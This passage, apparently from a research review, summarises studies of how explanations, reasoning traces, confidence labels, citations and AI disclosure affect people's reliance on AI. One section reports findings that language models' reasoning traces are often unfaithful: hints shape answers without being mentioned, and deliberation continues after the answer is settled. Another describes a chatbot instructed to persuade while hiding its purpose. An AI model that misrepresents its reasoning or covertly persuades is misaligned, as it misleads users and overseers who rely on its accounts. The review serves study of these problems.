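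Smaller experiments in the collection reported larger gains over people working alone, which may mean that some small studies with poor results went unpublished. The agents' work seems reasonably accurate, though a second AI system, from a different developer, re-examined only 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include after a full reading, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The agents left out papers that measured only users' impressions, so the analysis offers no evidence on trust.

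### Explanations with and without feedback

One reason for the poor results may be that participants rarely found out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only ten of the 74 papers included any participants who learned the correct answer after each case.

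When participants received explanations but no such feedback, they did worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.31, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. When they received both, they did better by 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. A plausible reason is that feedback helps people learn what an explanation indicates about whether the AI is right. A doctor who sees which part of a scan influenced the AI, and later sees the biopsy result, can learn that the AI tends to be wrong when it relies on the edge of the image. Without the biopsy result, the same highlighting may only make the AI look thorough.

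The evidence for this is thin, because the favourable estimate rests on 24 results and no study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or go without it. Berger and colleagues also note that people learn little from late or unreliable feedback, which is often the only kind available at work. For example, a loan officer who turns down an applicant never finds out whether they would have repaid.

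### What has improved appropriate reliance

None of these meta-analyses measured appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and listed the factors that improved appropriate reliance, worsened it or left it unchanged, but they counted findings and did not pool effect sizes.

| Effect on appropriate reliance | Factor, with number of papers |
|---|---|
| Improved | Cognitive forcing (1), second opinions (2), greater mental effort (1), deductive explanations (1) |
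| Worsened | Difficult tasks (2), poor first impression (1), self-assessment (1), domain knowledge (1) |
| No effect | Explanations by similar examples (3), explanations by features (2), displayed uncertainty (1) |

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice, for instance by making them wait for it. Most of the helpful factors made people do more of the thinking or consult someone else, while those that had no effect gave them more to look at. Deductive explanations, which apply a general rule to the case at hand, are an exception.

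Each entry rests on so few papers that one new experiment could move a factor to another row. "No effect" may also mean only that a study was too small to detect one. The list draws on only 13 of the 22 studies. The nine it leaves out include the hotel-review experiment described earlier, in which explanations slightly improved reliance, and the loan experiment, in which they made over-reliance much worse.

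Some entries are features a designer can add, and others are circumstances a designer has to accept, such as a difficult task. Circumstances also affect how much effort people make. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people are less likely to accept bad advice when a right answer is clearly worth the effort. For example, people will check an email to their boss more carefully than a judgement about the mood of a tweet. The studies of cognitive forcing and similar methods seldom measured how much people engaged with them, so it is unclear whether reliance improved because people thought harder about the advice.

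## Experiments on explanations and visible reasoning

Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree more with an AI's recommendations whether or not the recommendations were correct, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati recount in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). A faulty reason should make a wrong answer easier to catch, but many participants in such experiments may barely study the explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, suggest that people go by how fluent it is, or assume that a system that explains itself must be trustworthy.

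Also in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, which tries to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. This reduced over-reliance, but people had to work harder and disliked it. Developers will find such a feature hard to keep if users can switch to a product without it.

Cognitive forcing may not need to be tiring. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several versions on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. The version that focused on the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most without adding to mental load. Participants found a version built on "what if" questions more helpful, so a developer who relied on user ratings would have picked the less effective design.

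Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from it. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy. For example, if an AI says that 8,633 is not a prime number because 89 × 97 = 8,633, the user can confirm this with one multiplication. A page about how the AI searched for factors would take longer to read and wouldn't help the user verify the answer, so most people would skip it and go by instinct. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises this work as showing that the value of explanations depends on effort. The account could explain why the pooled effect of explanations is close to zero, since few of the explanations in those experiments made checking much easier.

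### Explanations from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. To see how people respond, Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those 13.

The same people then tried again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They changed their answers in only three of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, but asking for more explanation may make people surer without making them more accurate.

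Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 Americans. Each person answered eight yes-or-no style questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Only some of Theta's answers came with an explanation. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT to justify the right answer and, separately, the wrong one. Half of the answers had links to sources, but the figures below are for answers without links.

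| | Right answer, no explanation | Right answer, explanation | Wrong answer, no explanation | Wrong answer, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of Theta's justification (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

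Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6, but the difference between the two effects was not significant. People rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones. They were also much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which gave them one less chance to discover a mistake.

The high rate of agreement with wrong answers is partly due to the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible to begin with. The changes that explanations caused are a better guide to other settings than the rates themselves.

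Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, for example, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Agreement with the wrong answer was still 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions arose by chance on three particular questions, which may have been easier for other reasons, so the experiment can't show that the contradictions caused the whole difference.

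### Reasoning traces and arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues tested whether reasoning traces, or the summaries that companies often show instead, help people who can't solve a problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

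One of five groups of 25 people saw only the AI's answers. Each of the other four also saw the full trace, a short summary of it, a one-sided argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. Another model wrote these arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Judgements correct |
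|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

The paper also reports accuracy and recall (the share of right answers accepted), which can be used to check these figures. Since half the AI's answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected. The share of wrong answers accepted is therefore 100 plus recall minus twice the accuracy, which for the full trace is 100 + 76.0 − 2 × 60.4, or about 55%. By this method, people accepted 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones when they saw only the answer, 76% and 55% with the full trace, 75% and 58% with the one-sided argument, and 68% and 47% with arguments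 for and against. These figures are all within 1.5 points of those in the table, and the gaps probably come from slightly different sets of responses.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results for traces do not fit this conclusion. An explanation that merely persuades should increase acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, but the trace increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw the trace judged answers as accurately as those who saw arguments for and against. The results for the one-sided argument fit the conclusion slightly better, because people who saw it accepted the most wrong answers, but it too increased acceptance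 of right answers much more than of wrong ones.

The paper also states that traces increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but this share was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%. It was 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with both sides.

Every statistical test compares one of the other groups with the group that saw arguments for and against (the two-sided group), so none compares the trace with the answer alone. People who saw only the answer made fewer correct judgements than the two-sided group (p = 0.032), and people who saw the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the 15 comparisons the paper reports. The trace group did not differ significantly from the two-sided group in accuracy or in how many wrong answers it accepted.

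The groups were also too small to rule out either considerable harm or considerable benefit from the trace. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 95% interval for its effect on acceptance of wrong answers, from a decrease of 14 percentage points to an increase of 14. The true interval is probably wider, because each person judged several answers.

Participants said that 56.5% of the traces helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and were right in 56% of their judgements. When they did not, they accepted it 36% of the time and were right in 67%. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a muddled trace may be a useful warning. If so, a company that turns the trace into a neat summary may remove that warning. Participants found the one-sided argument the most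 helpful, at 83%, although a different model had written it afterwards, so it could not have been a record of how DeepSeek R1 worked.

Arguments for and against an AI's answer may work in a similar way. In one example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed possible errors, such as a wrong sign. A careful reader could notice that none of them was an actual error in the solution.

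Which design is better also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it were right 90 times in 100 and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Out of 100 answers, people who saw the trace would on average accept 5.4 wrong ones and reject 22.5 right ones, compared with 4.7 and 29 for people who saw both sides. The two-sided design would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were at least about nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. This is only an illustration, since people would presumably accept more answers from an AI they knew to be reliable, but it shows why results from an AI that is wrong half the time may not apply to a more accurate one.

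### Missing steps and confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied whether people notice flaws in the reasoning behind an AI's answers. They showed each of 800 online workers a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail.

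People reported an error in 69% of the explanations with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those with missing steps. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Missing steps are harder to notice because readers have to know what belongs in the argument, while contradictions and invented details appear in the text. The researchers acknowledge that some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state.

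Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common flaw in the reasoning of six AI models, which makes people's difficulty with them more serious. People can't yet rely on other AI systems to find them. When the researchers asked a model specifically to look for missing premises, it caught 90% of them but wrongly reported errors in half of the sound explanations.

People who missed a planted flaw rated their trust in the AI at 3.12 out of 7 on average, close to the 3.23 given by people who had read sound reasoning. Those who noticed the flaw gave an average of 1.99. Noticing a flaw may have lowered their trust, but people who already disagreed with the verdict may also have looked harder for one. Trust in the AI was strongly correlated with agreement with the verdict (0.82). Someone who uses a chatbot to confirm an opinion may therefore be the least likely to examine its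 reasoning.

The researchers also varied the wording. Some explanations used phrases such as "without doubt", while others used words such as "might" and "perhaps". People reported errors in 40.5% of the confident explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones, while trust hardly changed. These rates appear to include sound explanations, so the lower rate for confident explanations could partly reflect fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But the drop was largest for explanations with missing steps, where it means people missed more real errors.

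### Explanations in conversation

A conversation might solve some of these problems by letting people ask about what they don't understand. The loan experiment by He and colleagues described earlier, in which a language-model assistant made over-reliance much worse, also tested three other ways to present explanations. One group got a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as which facts about the applicant mattered most and what change would reverse the AI's decision. A second group got the same explanations through a scripted chat. A third used a version of that chat that compared the AI's reasons with the three factors each participant had named as most important.

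All of these groups kept a right answer less often than the advice-only group when the AI was wrong. Relative self-reliance was 0.57 with advice alone, 0.29 with the dashboard, 0.26 with the version that referred to participants' own reasons, 0.23 with the scripted chat and 0.11 with the language model. The language model group scored significantly lower than the dashboard group. Referring to participants' own reasons was meant to make them reconsider the case, much as cognitive forcing does, but it made no clear difference.

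People who used the scripted chat did correct more of the mistakes that the AI's advice could have fixed, 60% compared with 35% in the advice-only group. Their final accuracy was the highest of any group, at 67%, but the differences in accuracy between groups fell just short of statistical significance.

People who used the language model spent an average of 62 minutes on the experiment, compared with 22 for those who saw only the advice. They still had a poorer grasp of which factors the AI used than people with the dashboard or either scripted chat. He and colleagues attribute the over-reliance to an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. They added the language-model group after planning the main experiment, so its results need to be replicated, but they suggest that time spent with an explanation is a poor measure of how well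 someone has checked it.

### Why a trace may not show how the model reached its answer

A model's reasoning trace may leave out what determined the answer, even though it looks like a record of the model's thinking. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace "faithful" when it reflects the information the model relied on. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer only through the trace, and unfaithful when some information from the prompt bypasses the trace and affects the answer in a way the reader can't see.

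Researchers often test for shortcuts by planting a hint, such as a note in a multiple-choice question suggesting that the answer is C. If the model then switches to C but its trace contains only ordinary-looking calculations, the hint has affected the answer without appearing in the explanation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models frequently used hints without mentioning them.

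*Lie to Me* (2026) describes another method, in which researchers cut the trace short, reword it or insert a mistake, and then check whether the answer changes. If a serious mistake in the third step doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* expresses part of this idea mathematically. Let P be the prompt, C the trace and A the answer. The conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) measures how much the prompt still reveals about the answer to someone who already has the trace. If it is close to zero, the trace contains everything in the prompt that matters to the answer. The trace could still be unfaithful, because the model could have taken the answer straight from the prompt and written a complete justification for it. Checking whether the answer depended on the trace therefore requires a second test.

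*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when a model had internally settled on an answer with when that answer appeared in its trace. Across nine open-weight models and seven sets of problems, the two points often differed. Most commonly, the model had already settled on its answer while the trace continued as if the question were still open. A user who reads such a trace may be impressed by careful deliberation that had no effect on the result. The models had only 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in the largest systems.

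Training may be part of the cause. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), training rewards traces that lead to correct answers, whether or not each step follows from the one before. Asking the model what influenced it doesn't solve the problem either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found, as its title indicates, that reasoning models do not acknowledge the influence of their own traces.

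Traces are sometimes faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work from 2025 showing that they tend to be faithful when a model needs the written steps to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A trace for a hard calculation may therefore be more faithful than one for a question the model could have answered immediately.

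Whether faithfulness matters to a user depends on what the explanation is for. A valid proof shows that an answer is correct even if the model found it another way. But an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her a loan needs the real reasons, and a plausible substitute could conceal discrimination. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee correctness, since a trace can accurately reflect bad reasoning. Users also have trouble detecting unfaithful explanations. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who saw one response at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with faithful ones.

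### Whether explanations can calibrate trust

Some researchers think explanation is the wrong tool for calibrating trust. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that an accurate account of a large neural network is too complicated for most users to follow, while a simpler one leaves out or distorts what the network does and gives people a false sense that they understand it. They also argue that simplified accounts tend to be least accurate in borderline cases, where people most need help.

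Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they received predictions from a biased AI along with explanations. The explanations failed to protect the clinicians from the bias, but the figure combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations reduced accuracy further.

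Afroogh and colleagues propose instead that experts test AI systems against real outcomes and certify the ones that perform well. They compare this with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. With certification, users could know how much to trust a system overall without understanding neural networks. But, as with the known accuracy of the skin tool described earlier, they still would not know which answers to reject.

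The dilemma is also limited to explanations of the model. Anyone can check the factors of 8,633 by multiplying them, without knowing anything about the neural network that found them. Defenders of explanation can therefore accept much of the criticism and argue that explanations should help people check the answer instead of describing how the system works. Kim and colleagues' result on contradictions supports this view, as does the experiment in which people examined the assumptions behind a writing plan. Palod and colleagues' two-sided arguments may also help, but their experiment tests this idea only weakly because they deliberately chose problems that participants could not check for themselves.

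Designs that seem to make checking easier do not always change what people do. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gave 80 people reasoning for mathematical word problems, either in its usual form or rewritten as self-contained steps meant to be easy to verify. People found the rewritten version more useful and easier to use, but were no better at judging whether the reasoning was correct. The researchers suggest that its greater length may have cancelled out the benefit, as would be expected if people check less when checking takes more effort. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that links an AI's claims to evidence in research papers and found that it lowered trust without significantly changing reliance.

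An explanation can make checking easy only if there is something the user can check. A programmer can run a piece of code, and a student can substitute a solution back into an equation. There is no such test for whether a friend behaved badly, or for the moral judgements in Park and colleagues' experiment. For questions like these, an explanation may still include considerations the person had overlooked, but how convincing it sounds is a poor guide to whether it is right.

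## Experiments on confidence, sources and AI disclosure

Users who can't judge an AI's explanation could still use a statement of how likely the answer is to be wrong, a link to a source they trust more than the chatbot, or at least a notice that an AI wrote the text. Researchers have tested all three and found that these small cues change how much people trust an answer, but often by the same amount whether or not the cue is accurate.

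### Stated confidence and calibration

Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right. If a chatbot gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average size of this gap across all confidence levels, weighted by the number of answers at each level. If the same chatbot also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right, the gap at that level is zero, and the expected calibration error is 10 percentage points.

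Good calibration, like the known accuracy of the skin tool described earlier, doesn't show which answers are wrong. For that, confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers call this discrimination and usually measure it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

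Even a well-calibrated model may have to withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones if its confidence scores don't separate the two well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. If it withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong, it also withholds more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it would answer fewer than 40 and still get about two wrong.

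Users normally see a model's prose but not its internal confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o exam-style multiple-choice questions and trivia, and calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. People then read the answers with the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing, and people generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

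In another experiment, the researchers had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied their length. People's confidence rose with the model's stated certainty. It also rose with the length of the explanation, but people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read a single sentence.

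Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's real confidence. They reanalyzed their existing ratings, keeping only those in which the wording happened to fit. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when they rejected its answer they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who have another way to find the right one. Participants had no other way during the experiment, though at home they could have looked the answer up.

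These models are far weaker than current ones, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The absolute figures are therefore out of date, but people may well still take length as a sign of accuracy.

Warnings about uncertain passages can also make people too cautious. In a 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. The highlighting did more to reduce people's overall reliance on the model than to help them judge when to rely on it.

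### Labels that show confidence or sources

The largest recent study of such cues, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), combines interviews, a survey and an experiment. The researchers call these cues "factuality indicators", meaning anything added to an answer to help users judge whether it is true. At the time, several of the researchers worked for Meta, which has its own chatbot.

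They began by interviewing eight American users aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of a chatbot that gave advice on a medicine and labelled its confidence as high or low. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a figure such as 85% would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer followed its source. One woman assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. Even a perfectly calibrated 85% could therefore mislead, since someone who reads it as "already verified" will check too little.

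The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. About 81% said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days. About 96% said they checked answers at least some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. To check, they mostly searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources, and seldom asked the chatbot how confident it was. Even so, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a health question, compared with 42% for role-play and games.

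In the experiment, each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of one question and one answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half the versions were wrong. They recommended watering the plant every day, gave the acceleration as 8 metres per second squared instead of 2, or set the starting dose at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw one of these indicators:

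- a label reading high or low confidence
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- the same high or low rating in a more prominent speech bubble
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with confident or cautious wording in the answer

People were poor at spotting the errors. They rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 out of 5 and that of wrong answers 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence statement, ratings averaged 3.77 when the stated confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low, so it affected their judgement about as much as whether the answer was right. The form of the indicator mattered less. Labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. Ratings from people who saw an indicator often didn't differ from those of people who saw none.

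Warren and colleagues then told everyone whether the answer was correct and asked again, and the differences between indicators disappeared. Among people who had seen a statement of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. It fell further on average after high confidence than after low, which the researchers take as a reason for chatbots to err on the side of caution. Part of this difference may arise because high confidence had made people more favourable to begin with, so their trust had further to fall.

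Indicators can still matter despite this result. Each person saw only one answer, and once they knew whether it was right, a label could add little. Outside an experiment, users aren't immediately told whether an answer is right. A gardener may eventually see the plant rot, but many people never learn that an answer they acted on was wrong, so their first impression matters most.

The experiment also can't show whether accurate labels help, because both high and low confidence appeared with right and wrong answers, and the labels gave no indication of which answers were right. A chatbot whose low-confidence labels mostly fell on its mistakes might help users more. Participants didn't have to make any decisions, and the researchers recorded no behaviour. Participants rated medical answers lower than the others whatever the indicator. The researchers suggest that confidence labels had less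 influence on medical answers, but they found no significant difference between topics in the effect of high or low confidence.

Another large experiment suggests that marking confidence can lower trust, even when some of the marks indicate high confidence. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. One group saw some answers with only low-confidence passages highlighted, in orange, and others that also had high-confidence passages highlighted in green. Both versions reduced trust and made people less willing to share the answer. Perhaps any highlighting reminds readers that an answer can be wrong. If so, it makes them more wary in general, which is useful with an unreliable system and harmful with a good one.

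### Links and citations

Links differ from confidence scores because users can follow them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, a fictional AI called Theta answered difficult factual questions. The experiment also varied whether the answers came with three links.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
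| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation, links increased agreement with right answers by about 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. Designers want this combination, which explanations did not produce. Adding an explanation to the links brought back much of the over-reliance.

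Links without an explanation are still not the best choice for every system. Theta was wrong half the time, but if people kept accepting answers at the rates in the table, links alone would produce more correct final answers only when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate AI, adding an explanation would help with right answers more than it would hurt with wrong ones. People also preferred having both links and an explanation.

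Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still reached the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that gap may exist because more careful people clicked. In the researchers' smaller study, where people used ChatGPT over a video call and thought aloud, they checked sources in 64% of cases, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Being watched probably made them more diligent, which is a reason to doubt that people check sources as often as they say in surveys.

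Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. A chatbot can also cite pages that don't exist or don't support its answer. Such links can do harm because readers tend to trust an answer more when it has links.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to each ask a chatbot ten questions on anything they liked and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations from a web search on the answer, while others saw citations drawn at random from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five.

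The researchers conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, citations added 0.39 points and random ones lost 0.27 of that, which leaves random citations just 0.13 points ahead of none. But the citations appeared only as numbers in brackets, and people had to hover over a number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. In the other 90%, random and genuine citations looked identical, so readers could hardly have marked an answer down because its citations were irrelevant. Most of the 0.27 is probably a chance difference between fairly small groups of people. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

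People who hovered over citations gave lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues took this to mean that people check what they already distrust, and they found no clear drop in trust after people looked at a random citation. Many who saw an irrelevant address may not have noticed or cared.

Li and Aral's experiment is stronger evidence because it was much larger and the same people saw valid references on some answers and broken or invented ones on others. References increased trust and willingness to share as much when they were invalid as when they were valid. The researchers measured opinions and intentions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have acted on the false information.

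These results fit together if links make an answer look better supported to everyone but help people find mistakes only when the source is good and someone opens it. A company that adds links without checking that they support the answer gains trust without helping users much. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed chatbots' links to websites that didn't exist. They wanted to see the relevant passage quoted next to the claim, which would take less effort than opening a page. This seems sensible, although the tool mentioned earlier that tied claims to evidence in research papers lowered trust without clearly changing reliance. Many users have no links to check, since answers seldom contain them in the records of real conversations covered later.

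### People who disclose using AI

A person can also disclose AI use, as when a designer tells a client that AI helped with a logo. The question is then how much the client trusts the designer. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives some of the figures. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

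The penalty appeared however the disclosure was worded, and whether it was compulsory or voluntary. It was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann explain it as a loss of legitimacy, because people feel that someone who hands the work to an AI is not doing the job properly. Work by Rae, cited in *LLM or Human?* (2026), points in the same direction. Readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its author had used AI, but thought less of the author's qualifications and effort.

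Later experiments have found similar penalties in some settings but not others. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), disclosure lowered trust in news, while in advertising it sometimes raised trust and sometimes lowered it. All of those experiments used American, Dutch or British participants. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) compared three levels of detail about the use of AI in news writing and found that not every disclosure reduced trust, though the study had only 40 readers.

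The clearest exception comes from research writing. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which disclosure made scientific abstracts more trustworthy. Without it, readers speculated about whether an AI had written the text, and disclosure ended that speculation. Abstracts written by people and edited by a language model got the highest ratings for clarity, and those written entirely by a model scored lowest on quality and trust. The effect of disclosure on trust seems to depend on what people would otherwise assume. Disclosure is unwelcome if they assume a person did all the work, but it may be a relief if they already suspect an AI wrote everything and learn that it only corrected the grammar.

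Honest disclosure can be right even when it lowers trust. Suppose a student accepts a poor mark because she believes her professor read the essay closely, when in fact a model graded it. When the professor tells her, her trust falls because she has learned something true, and she can now ask for a second reading. Her trust may still fall too far, since the model may grade as fairly as the professor does, in which case she has no good reason to doubt the mark. The remedy for that is evidence about how well the model grades. Keeping quiet would protect her trust in the mark by leaving her with a false belief about who gave it.

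By disclosing AI use, the professor loses trust that silence would have preserved, at least for a while. In their account for the University of Arizona, the researchers warn that people who stay silent and are exposed later lose even more trust. Someone who doesn't expect exposure may take the risk, and an institution that judges staff by how much students trust them would encourage it. But not everyone who stays silent is weighing that risk. *Expectations and Practices* cites a survey of 777 researchers in which the likely reasons for not disclosing AI use included people's belief that their own use was appropriate and the sense that everyone now uses AI.

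### Chatbots that say they are AI

When a chatbot discloses that it is an AI, people usually know already. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people are told when they are interacting with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a notice in the week before the rule took effect.

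The 1,500 British participants each talked with a chatbot about a policy issue, such as a proposed tax or law, for two to six turns. The chatbot had instructions to argue for one side with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group got no notice. Another group saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both saying that the content was AI-generated. Another saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

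| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made practically no difference to persuasion, how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they thought it was. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect on persuasion of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of those who saw the label, 98% remembered it. But in every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99% knew they had been talking to an AI, and almost 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label. An AI label also did not reduce the influence of sycophantic advice in an experiment described in the next section.

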